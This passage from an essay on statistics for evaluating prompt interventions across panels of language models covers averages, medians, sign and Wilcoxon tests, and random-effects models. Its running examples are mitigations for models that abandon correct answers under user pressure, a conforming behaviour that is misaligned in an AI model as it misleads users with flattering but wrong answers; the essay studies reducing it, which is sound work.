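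A result can pass such a check even when most models got worse. In the invented panel where 14 models lose 1 point and nine gain 12, removing three of the nine gainers still leaves an average of (6 × 12 − 14) / 20 = +2.9, so the average stays positive in all 2,047 exclusions of up to three models. The checks miss the harm because they detect dependence on a few models, and the gains here came from nine.

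### The median and the trimmed mean

The median, the middle value when the changes are in order, is less sensitive to extreme results than the average. It is negative whenever more than half the models get worse. Under Devil's Advocate, 14 of 23 models got worse on MMLU, so the median change must be negative, although the average is positive. In the step-by-step test by Cao and colleagues, the median changes are +0.25 in English and −0.14 in Chinese.

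But a positive median means only that at least half the models improved. Empowered Persona and Reflection both have positive medians on MMLU, although eight models got worse with one intervention and two got worse with the other. The median also doesn't reflect the size of the biggest gains and losses. If Llama-3-8B had gained 50 points in English, the median would still be +0.25.

A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Without the largest gain and the largest loss, the average from the step-by-step test falls from +0.76 to +0.42 in English and from +0.29 to +0.01 in Chinese. This suggests that Llama-3-8B accounted for much of the original averages. But trimming always removes the worst-affected models, whose results may matter most to the people running them.

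The ordinary mean is still the right choice for estimating a total. If twenty users each run a different model, their total gain is twenty times the mean, and twenty times the median or trimmed mean could be far from it. Reporting the median next to the mean takes little effort and would have alerted readers to the problem with Devil's Advocate.

### Guidance on error bars

Until recently, model evaluations seldom included error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out a framework that later work has built on. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions and recommends comparing scores question by question. If d is the difference between one model's scores on a question with and without an intervention, the standard error of the average difference is √(Var(d) / n), where n is the number of questions.

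This paired comparison is more precise than comparing two overall scores, because a question that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other. Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half the problems, an unpaired test can detect a difference of 11 points, and a paired test can detect one of 8 points. Averaging repeated answers to each problem as well lowers the detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing also helps when results are averaged across models. Hussain and Nielbo's interval for the average conformity rate on MMLU is 17 points wide, because models conform to very different degrees. Their intervals for the mitigations are only 6 or 7 points wide, because each model is compared with itself.

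Miller also recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text. On DROP, a reading test with 588 passages and 9,622 questions, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026) provides software for paired and clustered comparisons, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's method from two models to many. The extension treats the questions as a sample but the models as fixed, so it is better suited to ranking those particular models than to drawing conclusions about models in general.

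The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft advice on running and reporting benchmark tests in January 2026, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A month later, NIST's *New Report* distinguished accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and explained that each needs its own interval. The same distinction applies to a model panel. An average for these 23 models has a smaller margin of error than an average for all models like them, and a report should state which average it gives.

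Even a carefully computed interval omits the uncertainty from whatever the experiment held constant. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined tests in which one language model grades text. He found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small once he accounted for the choice of grading model and the wording of the prompt. Hussain and Nielbo used one wording for each mitigation, so their intervals do not include the error from the choice of wording.

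### The average model and the default setting

People use particular models, so a company that uses Yi-1.5-34B-Chat can test a mitigation on that model and has little reason to care about the average effect on 22 others.

The pooled average is useful to someone who has to recommend one default for many models. The maintainers of a software library for multi-agent systems, for example, might include a standard instruction without knowing which models their users will connect. If every model in the population is equally likely, the pooled average is the improvement a user can expect. If some are more popular, the maintainers can weight them accordingly. On GPQA, they would have good reason to choose Empowered Persona over Question Distillation, even though Empowered Persona harmed one more model.

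That choice assumes that a point lost in one model matters as much as a point gained in another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends mean accuracy for typical performance but worst-case statistics for assessing risk. If losing 5 points would make some users' systems unsafe, while gaining 5 would be a minor convenience for the rest, the maintainers would need to know how many models lost that much before making the instruction a default.

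## The case for counting the models helped and harmed

"This intervention helps most models" is a claim about how many models improve, so the most direct evidence for it is a count. "Two of the 23 models got worse" is also easy to understand, even for a reader who has never heard of Resistance and doesn't know whether 5 points is a lot.

A count also limits the influence of any one model, since a gain of 30 points counts the same as a gain of 1. Demšar (2006) made this argument in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* about an older kind of machine-learning study that compared two programs on many data sets. An average lets an excellent result on one data set make up for poor results on the others, and Demšar thought most people would prefer a program that does well on as many problems as possible.

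Demšar's other complaint about averages was that scores from different data sets may not be comparable. The same problem arises when researchers score models on different scales. If one model's accuracy rises by 3 percentage points and another's rating from a human judge rises by 0.4 on a ten-point scale, the average of 3 and 0.4 is meaningless, but both models still improved.

### Counting rules

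Each model counts as improved, tied or worse depending on the sign of its change, regardless of size. A report should give all three counts. Hussain and Nielbo give only the number of models that got worse, so some of the 21 models that Reflection did not make worse on MMLU may have tied rather than improved.

Each model should also count only once. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook on combining medical trial results, advises counting only one outcome per study. A model tested on three benchmarks therefore needs a rule that turns three results into one verdict. In *The effect direction plot revisited*, Hilton Boon and Thomson (2020) used such a rule for housing studies that each measured several aspects of health. They recorded a direction for a study only if at least 70% of its related outcomes pointed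 the same way, and otherwise marked it as unclear. Under that rule, a model tested on three benchmarks would get a direction only if all three agreed.

Some researchers might prefer to count very small changes, say those within 1 point of zero, as ties. McKenzie and Brennan are wary of such cut-offs because they vary between reviews and readers often cannot reproduce them. A cut-off is easier to defend if the researchers chose it before seeing the results.

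### The sign test

Even a useless intervention will make some models score better and others worse. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each model were equally likely to go either way. For a panel of n models with no ties, the probability that w or fewer get worse is

P = [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,w)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. The two-sided p-value is twice this probability, because a split just as uneven in the other direction would have been equally surprising. If most of the models got worse, w is the number that improved instead.

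Reflection made 2 of 23 models worse on MMLU. If each model were independently as likely to get better as worse, all 2²³ = 8,388,608 patterns of results would be equally likely. At most two models get worse in 277 of those patterns: 1 with none worse, 23 with one and 253 with two. Doubling that fraction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.00007.

The table shows the same calculation for all five mitigations on MMLU, assuming no ties. The last column gives a 95% Wilson interval for the share of similar models that would score better. The Wilson method is one of two that McKenzie and Brennan suggest.

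| Mitigation | Worse | Improved | Two-sided p | 95% interval for share improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 2 | 21 | 0.00007 | 73% to 98% |
| Question Distillation | 4 | 19 | 0.003 | 63% to 93% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | 6 | 17 | 0.035 | 54% to 87% |
| Empowered Persona | 8 | 15 | 0.21 | 45% to 81% |
| Devil's Advocate | 14 | 9 | 0.40 | 22% to 59% |

Question Distillation, Anchored Reconsideration and Empowered Persona have almost the same average gain, but the evidence that each one helps most models differs greatly in strength. Empowered Persona helped 15 models and harmed 8. Its average gain is probably real, but a 15 to 8 split could easily arise by chance, so the data do not establish that it would help more than half of similar models.

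The result for Devil's Advocate is also inconclusive. The interval for the share of models it improves runs from about a fifth to nearly three fifths, so the p-value of 0.40 does not show that the method harms as many models as it helps.

Five tests on the same data are more likely than one to produce a low p-value by chance. Demšar recommends correcting for this with methods such as Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest of the five p-values with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4, and so on until one is above its threshold. Reflection and Question Distillation pass, but Anchored Reconsideration fails because its p-value of 0.035 is above 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017.

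Ties can also affect the result. Demšar recommends dividing them equally between the two sides, leaving one out if their number is odd, because he treats a tie as evidence of no difference. Others drop them. In Demšar's example, one version of a decision-tree program beat another on ten data sets, lost on two and tied on two. Dropping the ties gives a split of 10 to 2 and a p-value of 0.039, while dividing them gives 11 to 3 and 0.057.

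The gap is wider when ties are common. Hilton Boon and Thomson, who left unclear studies out of their tests, warn about a hypothetical review of 20 studies in which eight are positive, one is negative and 11 are unclear. The test uses only nine studies and gives p = 0.039, although most of the studies are unclear. Demšar's rule would make the split 13 to 6 and the p-value about 0.17.

### How small a panel can be

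If every model in a panel of n models improves, the two-sided p-value is 2 / 2ⁿ. Five out of five gives 0.0625, and six out of six gives 0.031. A panel of five cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the gains are. Demšar's table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant at 0.05, so it is safer to calculate the exact probability. The two-model test by Weng and colleagues could not have produced a p-value below 0.5.

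The next table shows how many models a panel needs before the test can tolerate exceptions.

| Models that got worse | Smallest panel with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 17 |

The flattery test by Pulipaka and colleagues passes easily, because all eight assistants improved (p = 0.008). But a panel of eight fails the test if even one model doesn't improve. If an intervention improves 80% of all models, the chance that eight drawn at random all improve is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the test would usually miss it. With 23 models, at least 17 must improve to pass, and the chance of that is about 84%.

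Hilton Boon and Thomson ran into the same limit when they re-analysed studies of home heating and insulation. Housing conditions improved in all nine studies with a clear direction (p = 0.004). General health improved in five and worsened in one, a lopsided split that still gives p = 0.22. They advise against calling such patterns significant or not significant, and would use the test mainly as a reminder of how uncertain a count is.

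### Counting directions and counting significant results

Researchers who combine studies call this kind of tally vote counting, and it has a poor reputation. McKenzie and Brennan accept counting how many studies favour a treatment and how many favour the alternative, regardless of statistical significance. They reject counting statistically significant results, because a study too small to detect a useful effect then counts as evidence that there is none. Two studies could find the same effect, but only the larger would count as showing a benefit.

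Suppose an intervention raises accuracy by 3 points in every one of 23 models, and each measured change has a standard error of 2 points. A model's result is significant only if the measured gain exceeds about 3.9 points, which happens 32% of the time. On average, about seven models would show a significant gain, so someone counting only significant gains might report that the intervention worked in fewer than a third of the models, even though it helped all 23. A measured gain is above zero 93% of the time, so counting every model with a measured gain would typically give 21 or 22.

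Counting significant results becomes less reliable as researchers test more models. If they call an intervention effective only when more than half of the models show a significant gain, their chance of reaching the right conclusion in this example is about 20% with five models and 4% with 23. McKenzie and Brennan cite a general proof by Hedges and Vevea that the method's power tends to zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effects at least moderate.

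Demšar argued against counting only significant wins and losses, a practice usually defended on the grounds that some wins and losses are random. He imagined one program beating another on all of 1,000 data sets, but never by a significant margin. Luck could explain any one of those wins, but not all of them. Between 1999 and 2003, the share of relevant papers at a leading machine-learning conference that counted significant wins and losses ranged from 4% to 16% a year.

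McKenzie and Brennan recommend counting directions when studies report little more than the direction of their results, but they prefer to combine the effects when they can. In their worked example, which uses invented data, 15 trials compare midwife-led maternity care with other care. Of the 12 that report a direction, ten favour midwife-led care. The p-value is 0.039, but the interval for the share of effects that favour midwife-led care runs from 55% to 95%. Someone who has tested a panel of language models nearly always knows the size of each change, so their reason for counting directions seldom applies. The better reason for counting is that readers want to know how many models improved.

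McKenzie and Brennan also point out that phrases such as "most studies found" are vote counts, often made without a stated rule. The same is true of a claim that a prompt "improves most models".

### Small effects that point the same way

Counting how many models improve and how many get worse can reveal a pattern that is too weak to see in any one model. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) used such a count in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, where they asked nine models (three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5) to predict chemical properties from text descriptions of molecules. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and true values, multiplied by 100. Each test had only 150 molecules, so a typical 95% interval for one model's score was about 26 points wide, and most differences between individual scores were within the noise.

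One of their experiments withheld information from the prompt. At first the models saw the name of the property and 1,000 examples in ordinary chemical notation. In the most restricted version, the prompt did not mention chemistry, and the researchers had disguised the notation and rescaled the values. For lipophilicity, which measures how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water, the correlation fell in eight of the nine models, by 17.5 points on average across all nine. The fall was statistically significant individually in only the three strongest models, so counting significant results would have given three out of nine. Counting every model whose correlation fell gave eight out of nine, with a one-sided p-value of 0.02.

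A one-sided test counts only splits at least as uneven as the observed one in the predicted direction, so its p-value is half the two-sided one, or 0.039 here. It is reasonable when the researchers fixed the direction in advance and a result the other way would not matter. For a mitigation, a result the other way means most models got worse, so the two-sided test is the better choice.

Another eight-out-of-nine result in the study is weaker evidence. Busch and colleagues report that giving models 1,000 examples instead of none improved predictions in eight of nine cases, again with p = 0.02. These cases come from only three models, the largest of each family, each tested on three data sets, and one model's results on different data sets may be correlated. Across all nine models and three data sets, 17 of 27 cases improved (p = 0.12). Busch and colleagues explain that they limited the claim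 to the largest models because this wider result was not significant. Choosing a subgroup after seeing the results makes a low p-value easier to obtain.

Separate counts for each data set are more informative than the total. The examples improved predictions of atomization energy in eight of nine models but predictions of lipophilicity in only two.

### Nikolakopoulos's objection

The sign test treats each result as the flip of a coin, with the same chance of heads every time. Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, argues that real studies don't behave like this. The probability that study i shows a positive effect is

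πᵢ = Φ(√Nᵢ × δᵢ)

where Nᵢ is the number of participants, δᵢ is the true effect divided by the standard deviation of individual results, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the true effect is 0.05, a study with 100 participants has a 69% chance of a positive result and a study with 400 has an 84% chance. The probabilities all equal one half only if the treatment has no effect in any study. Otherwise they differ, and the count follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which allows each coin its own bias.

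Nikolakopoulos uses 12 invented studies to show how counting positive results can mislead. In seven, the true effect is positive, but the effect or the study is so small that the chance of a positive result is only 55%. In the other five, the true effect is negative and the chance of a positive result is 5%. Although most of the true effects are positive, the sign test has a 12.6% chance of indicating harm and less than a 0.1% chance of indicating benefit. The usual 95% intervals for the share of positive effects contain the true share only about two thirds of the time. When ten of the 12 true effects are positive instead of seven, the intervals contain the true share less than 12% of the time. He acknowledges that these scenarios are extreme.

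The objection is weaker when every model answers the same questions, because giving each model the same number of questions removes one of the two reasons for unequal probabilities. For Resistance, the numbers are only roughly equal, since each model faces the questions it first answered correctly. The other reason remains, because an intervention rarely affects all models equally, but it does less harm on a long test. As the number of questions grows, each probability approaches 0 or 1, and nearly every model shows the true direction of its effect. Nikolakopoulos's misleading results depend on studies in which the positive effects are barely detectable, which is a greater risk with the roughly 158 GPQA questions per model than with the thousands from MMLU.

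The binomial formula can also be correct when models respond differently. Nikolakopoulos treats the studies as a fixed set, each with its own probability. But if the models are independent random draws from a large population, every draw has the same chance of producing a model that scores better, and the count follows a binomial distribution. The count then estimates the share of models that would *score* better on a test of that length. In the first scenario that share is 34%, although the treatment truly helps in 58% of the studies. The gap closes as tests get longer. However, few panels are random samples, and related models may not be independent draws.

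Testing models on the same questions creates a problem that Nikolakopoulos does not discuss. Both the binomial and the Poisson-binomial distributions assume independent results, but models that answer the same questions share some of their error. Suppose an intervention has no effect on any of 23 models, and the errors in their measured changes follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between models. The number of models that appear to get worse is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 23. Fourteen of those 24 counts give a p-value below 0.05, so the sign test would give a false positive 58% of the time, compared with 3.5% if the results were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the rate would be about 18%.

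Real differences between models reduce the problem by making a shared error less likely to push every model the same way. Long tests also reduce it, because the shared error in them is small. Results from 23 models that answered the same 150 questions, with changes of a point or two, would deserve much more suspicion than the MMLU results for Reflection. Nikolakopoulos would prefer researchers to plot the directions of change and make no claim about significance. That avoids a misleading p-value, but the reader must still judge whether a split such as 15 to 8 could be chance.

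### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise between averaging and counting. It uses the order of the changes by size but not the sizes themselves:

1. Rank the changes from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs.
2. Add up the ranks of the models that improved (R⁺) and the ranks of those that got worse (R⁻).
3. Call the smaller of the two sums T, and compare it with the values that chance would produce.

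For more than about 25 models, the comparison can use the formula

z = [T − n(n + 1) / 4] / √[n(n + 1)(2n + 1) / 24]

and a z below −1.96 corresponds to a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Published tables give exact limits for smaller panels.

Cao and colleagues tried a step-by-step prompt on eight models. In English, four improved and four got worse, so the sign test gives p = 1.

| Model | Change (points) | Rank |
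|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | −0.13 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.63 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.95 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.23 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.30 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +1.66 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.52 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | +4.87 | 8 |

The gains have ranks 2, 6, 7 and 8, which add up to 23, and the losses have ranks 1, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 13. The gains are generally larger, and the p-value falls to 0.55, which is still far from significant. If Llama-3-8B had gained much more, the average would be higher, but the model's rank and the test result would be the same.

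Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon test in 2006 for comparing two programs across many data sets. The usual choice at the time was the paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error. Demšar objected that the t-test needs comparable scores, can be distorted by extreme results and, with fewer than about 30 data sets, relies on normally distributed differences, which so few data sets cannot confirm. The Wilcoxon test relaxes these requirements and is usually better than the sign test at detecting a real difference. In the decision-tree example, the rank sums were 93 and 12, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. The sign test gave 0.039 or 0.057, depending on how ties were treated.

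The advice also applies to language models, with models taking the place of data sets. Demšar compared two programs on each data set, and here each model is compared with and without the intervention. Demšar also required a reliable score on each data set, so the test here must be long enough to measure each model's change well.

The Wilcoxon test lacks some of the advantages of a count. It requires changes whose sizes can be at least roughly compared, so it cannot combine accuracy points with ratings on another scale. It can also favour an intervention that makes most models worse. Suppose that in a panel of 30 models, 16 get slightly worse and the other 14 all gain more than any of those 16 lost. The ranks of the losses add up to 136 and those of the gains to 329, which gives a p-value just under 0.05 in favour of the intervention.

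## The case for estimating the spread of effects

Suppose an intervention's true effects on models are normally distributed, with a mean of +3 points and a standard deviation of 2. About 7% of models then actually get worse, or one or two in a panel of 23. If each measured change also has a standard error of 3 points, about 20% of models will appear to get worse, or nearly five of the 23. A test with nine times as many questions would cut the standard error to 1 point and the expected number of models that appear to get worse to about two, even with the same intervention and models.

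The number of models that appear to get worse depends partly on the length of the test, because a shorter test has more sampling error. Subtracting that error from the observed spread of effects leaves the spread of the true effects, which a tester can use to work out what share of models an intervention really helps or harms.

### The random-effects model

The usual tool is the random-effects model, which splits each measured change into three parts:

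dᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here μ is the average true effect across all models of the kind tested, uᵢ is the difference between model i's true effect and that average, and eᵢ is sampling error. If μ is +3 and uᵢ is −4, the model's true effect is −1. If its sampling error is +2, its measured change is +1, and a count of improved models would include it.

In the standard version, the deviations uᵢ are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The errors eᵢ are also normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviation sᵢ is the standard error of that model's change. The deviations and errors are independent, so the variance of the measured changes is τ² + sᵢ². A tester can observe the total variance and estimate sᵢ from the answers to individual questions. Subtracting the error variance from the total leaves τ².

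Padgett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) applied this model to a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, as they describe in *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses for wave 1*. They estimated the link between a childhood experience and adult well-being separately in each country, then combined the 22 estimates. The average and τ describe a population of countries that these 22 would represent. Padgett and colleagues acknowledge that this population is hypothetical, and they publish every country's result for readers who prefer not to rely on it. Using the model on a panel of 23 language models also requires assuming a hypothetical population that the panel would represent.

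### Q, I² and τ

Take the five models with changes of +8, +3, −1, −1 and −2, whose average is +1.4, and suppose that each change has a standard error of 1.5 points. Cochran's Q compares the differences between models with the differences that sampling error would produce:

Q = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / sᵢ²

where d̄ is the average change, with more weight on the more precisely measured models. The squared deviations from +1.4 add up to 69.2, so Q = 69.2 / 2.25 = 30.8. If all five models had the same true effect, Q would average n − 1, or 4. These models clearly differ.

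I² turns Q into a percentage, the share of the observed variation that sampling error does not explain:

I² = 1 − (n − 1) / Q

or zero if the result is negative. Here it is 1 − 4 / 30.8 = 87%.

τ is in points, like the changes themselves. When all the standard errors are equal, τ² is the ordinary variance of the changes minus the squared standard error, which is 69.2 / 4 − 2.25 = 15.05, so τ is about 3.9 points. When the standard errors differ, a method such as the Paule–Mandel estimator, which Padgett and colleagues used, searches for the τ² that makes the observed spread match the expected one.

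I² depends on the length of the test as well as on how much the effects differ, though researchers often report it as if it measured only the latter. Tong warns in *Computing the absolute measure of heterogeneity in meta-analysis* that it climbs rapidly towards 1 as samples grow. With τ fixed at 3.9 points, I² is 63% if each change has a standard error of 3 points, 87% at 1.5 points and 98% at 0.5 points. A panel tested on thousands of questions will nearly always have a high I², even if the differences between models are too small to matter, so τ is more useful to someone choosing a mitigation.

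### The prediction interval

A confidence interval for the average gives a range for μ. A prediction interval gives a range for the true effect on one new model, so it must also allow for the differences between models:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

Hats mark estimates, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier close to 2 that is larger for small panels. For the five models, the confidence interval runs from −3.8 to +6.6 and the prediction interval from −10.5 to +13.3.

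More models shrink SE but not τ. The next table keeps the same average and spread and changes only the size of the panel.

| Models in the panel | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±5.2 | ±11.9 |
| 23 | ±1.8 | ±8.2 |
| 100 | ±0.8 | ±7.7 |
| 1,000 | ±0.3 | ±7.6 |

With a thousand models, we could estimate the average effect to within a third of a point, but the effect on the next model would still be uncertain by more than 7 points either way. That uncertainty reflects real differences between models, which a larger panel would measure more precisely but not reduce.

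The confidence interval and the prediction interval can differ greatly in width. *Computer-Controlled Virtual Humans in Patient-Facing Systems* combined 44 outcomes from 26 studies of animated characters that talk to patients. The average benefit was 0.166 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.039 to 0.292, which excludes zero. The prediction interval ran from −0.548 to 0.879. If the true effects are normally distributed with the review's τ² of 0.12, about 32% of them are below zero, even though I² was only 49%.

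### The share of models helped and the share harmed

A prediction interval that includes zero leaves open whether harm is rare or common. Mathur and VanderWeele, in *New metrics for meta-analyses of heterogeneous effects*, propose reporting two shares instead. One is the share of true effects above a threshold that counts as a meaningful benefit. The other is the share below a threshold in the opposite direction. Under a normal curve, for a gain of at least g points and a loss of at least h points:

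share helped = 1 − Φ((g − μ) / τ)

share harmed = Φ((−h − μ) / τ)

where Φ is again the standard normal probability. For the five models, with thresholds of a 2-point gain and a 1-point loss, these formulas give 44% helped and 27% harmed. The remaining 29% change too little to matter.

Thresholds keep trivial losses from counting as harm, but researchers have to choose them. Padgett and colleagues set theirs before the analysis and stress that they are a way to see the distribution, not strict cut-offs.

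The formulas depend on the normal curve. A later version of the method avoids this by moving each measured change towards the average and then counting:

calibrated change = μ̂ + (dᵢ − μ̂) × √(τ̂² / (τ̂² + sᵢ²))

The square root is always below 1, and it is smaller for models with noisier results, so those results move further toward the average. When the standard errors are equal, the calibrated changes have a standard deviation of exactly τ. Each share is the proportion of calibrated changes beyond its threshold.

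For the five models, the multiplier is 0.93 and the calibrated changes are +7.6, +2.9, −0.8, −0.8 and −1.8 points. Two models gain at least 2 points and one loses at least 1 point, which is close to the normal-curve estimates. But three of the five calibrated changes (60%) are negative, whereas the normal curve gives 36% because it cannot represent one large gain among several small losses.

Now suppose the same five changes had standard errors of 4 points. Almost all of the variation could then be noise. τ falls to 1.1, the multiplier falls to 0.27, and even the worst model's calibrated change is +0.5. By a raw count, most models would still have gotten worse.

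Padgett and colleagues use the calibrated version by default because 22 countries are too few to rely on the normal formulas, although the two gave similar answers in their tests. One of their results shows what the shares add to the average. Adults whose parents never married were, on average, about as likely to feel capable in most things they do as those whose parents were married (a risk ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference). But the estimated risk ratio was above 1.10 in 18% of countries and below 0.90 in 5%.

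The shares need their own margins of error. The R function *prop_stronger*, from the MetaUtility package, calculates the shares, and its documentation describes a bootstrap for estimating the margins. The function also offers a method based on the sign test, which performed adequately in simulations when the effects varied a lot but not when they varied less.

### A check on the 23 models

Hussain and Nielbo did not estimate τ for their mitigations, but their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. On the matched MMLU questions, the intervals for Devil's Advocate and Reflection are both 7.1 points wide. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error of each average is 1.81 points. Multiplying by √23 gives a standard deviation across models of about 8.7 points for both mitigations.

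Part of the spread on MMLU is sampling noise. The average model had answered about 220 of its 300 sampled questions correctly alone. If a mitigation changed the result on 15% of those, the standard error of one model's change would be about 2.6 points. Removing this noise would lower the spread only from 8.7 to about 8.3 points, so the spread mostly reflects real differences between models.

A normal curve with the same average and standard deviation as the models' effects gives an expected number of models with effects below zero, which can be compared with the counts of models that got worse on the full question pools.

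| Mitigation | Average change | Standard deviation across models | Expected worse, normal curve | Actual worse count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | 8.7 | 10 | 14 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | 7.2 | 6 | 4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | 8.6 | 7 | 8 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | 8.6 | 7 | 6 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | 8.7 | 4 | 2 |

The curve fits the three methods in the middle fairly well. It predicts four fewer losses than Devil's Advocate produced and two more than Reflection did. A long tail of large gains could explain both errors, because it raises the average and the standard deviation while most models sit below the average. Most models can then fall below zero if the average is close to zero, as with Devil's Advocate, but stay above zero if the average is well above it, as with Reflection.

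Two other facts support this. All five confidence intervals extend further above the average than below it, as bootstrap intervals do when a few results are unusually high. The models that conform most readily also have far more room to improve than the rest, which is an obvious cause of such high results.

The mismatch is still weak evidence. If each model had a 43% chance of getting worse under Devil's Advocate, as the normal curve implies, 14 or more of the 23 would get worse about 7% of the time. For Reflection, two or fewer would get worse about 18% of the time. The intervals and the counts also come from different sets of questions, and some of the 14 losses may be tiny. Within this panel, the results for Devil's Advocate are lopsided, since the average change is positive and the median is negative. It is much less certain that they would be lopsided among mid-sized open-weight models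 in general.

Sampling noise matters far more on SimpleQA. Reflection's average effect there is +10.0 points, with an interval of +6.9 to +13.2. That interval implies a standard deviation of 7.7 points across models, which under a normal distribution would put about two models below zero. But the matched set has only about 26 initially correct answers per model, so a 10-point gain has a standard error of at least 5.9 points. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves a τ of no more than about 5 points and an expected number of harmed models below one. This is consistent with the full pool, which has roughly 400 initially correct answers per model and in which no model got worse.

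### Agents, probes and new datasets

Researchers have begun to use random-effects models on AI systems. In the largest example, *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 attempts by software agents to fix real programming problems. The agents came in 126 configurations, each pairing a language model with a framework that supplies its tools and workflow. Ma and colleagues treated each configuration as a separate study and asked whether behaviours associated with success in one were also associated with success in the others.

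For each habit, a rank correlation from −1 to +1 measures its association with success within each configuration. A positive value means that less of the habit goes with success. These are associations, not effects of an intervention, but the statistical problem is the same. For the habits below, 119 configurations had enough successes and failures to include. The counts leave out configurations with a correlation near zero.

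| Habit | Average correlation | I² | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns taken | +0.320 | 91.4% | 111 | 4 |
| Share of actions spent exploring | +0.018 | 89.4% | 61 | 44 |
| Share of turns with an error | +0.006 | 69.4% | 47 | 48 |
| Share of errors soon followed by another | +0.046 | 45.0% | 76 | 13 |

I² is highest for the number of turns. Shorter attempts were associated with success in nearly every configuration, but the strength of the association varied. The error rate has a lower I², and the direction of its association with success is split almost evenly across configurations. I² alone cannot distinguish variation in strength from variation in direction, so Ma and colleagues report the signs alongside it.

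Pure noise around zero, however, would also give a split of about 47 to 48, so they go too far in calling a balanced split direct evidence that a habit plays opposite roles in different configurations. The I² of 69% does make noise an unlikely explanation, so the two measures should be read together.

Estimating τ makes the disagreement over errors easier to judge. A configuration with about 500 attempts, half of them successful, has a standard error of roughly 0.05, and combining that with I² gives a τ of about 0.08 for the error rate. A normal curve then puts about 11% of configurations above +0.1 and 9% below −0.1. Real reversals probably exist, but most of the 95 correlations are weak. For the number of turns, the same calculation gives a τ of about 0.17 and an expected three configurations with negative correlations, compared with four in the data.

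Ma and colleagues also tried to explain the spread with a meta-regression, which measures how much τ² falls when the analysis includes a characteristic of the configurations. The framework explained 64% of the variance in the link between turns and success, and the language model's family explained 10%. With 43 frameworks, the labels would explain some of the variance by chance. When the framework labels were shuffled at random, they still explained 33% on average, and for six of the 13 continuous habits the real labels explained no more than chance would allow. A panel of 23 models from 19 families could not support an analysis by family, but it could support a meta-regression on one number per model, such as how often the model conforms without a mitigation.

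Many AI studies test each model on several datasets, so effects can vary between datasets as well as between models. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to judge whether a statement is true, on 16 models and three datasets. They found that common probes do not give a reliable signal that transfers. A complete set of results for one probe would contain 48 effects, but the three from each model are not independent. Pooling them properly requires another term in the random-effects model, so that differences between models and differences between datasets each have their own standard deviation. Someone with a new model needs the standard deviation between models, while someone with a new dataset needs the one between datasets.

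*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that label emotions without special training with smaller models trained on labelled examples, using ten collections of social-media posts. The three best untrained systems were on average about one point behind models trained on the same dataset, but on single datasets either approach could win by up to 22 points. The untrained systems beat models trained on a different dataset by 8 to 15 points. Piccolo and colleagues say that a result holds "on our datasets" when the average is significant, and call it generalisable to new datasets only when a random-effects analysis supports it too. Against one of the two models trained on a different dataset, the untrained systems' average advantage was significant, but the random-effects analysis did not support it.

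### Does the normal curve invent harm?

A normal curve has no lower limit, so whenever τ is above zero it implies that some models get worse, even if none in the panel did. Replicability-Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* argues that this creates phantom effects. Its example is a meta-analysis of terror management studies, which examine how reminders of death affect people. The prediction interval ran from −1.05 to 1.77, which implies that roughly three in ten true effects go against the theory, yet the data contained few negative estimates. A selection model that kept the normal curve produced a negative average of −0.336. A more flexible model, which estimated the distribution's shape from the data, gave an average of 0.80 and a median of 0.62.

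In psychology, it is hard to know whether negative effects are missing because they never occurred or because nobody published them. This is easier to check in a panel of models, provided the researchers report every model they tested, because readers can count the models that got worse. The MMLU results suggest that the objection to the normal curve is correct but incomplete. The curve overstated the harm from Reflection and understated the harm from Devil's Advocate.

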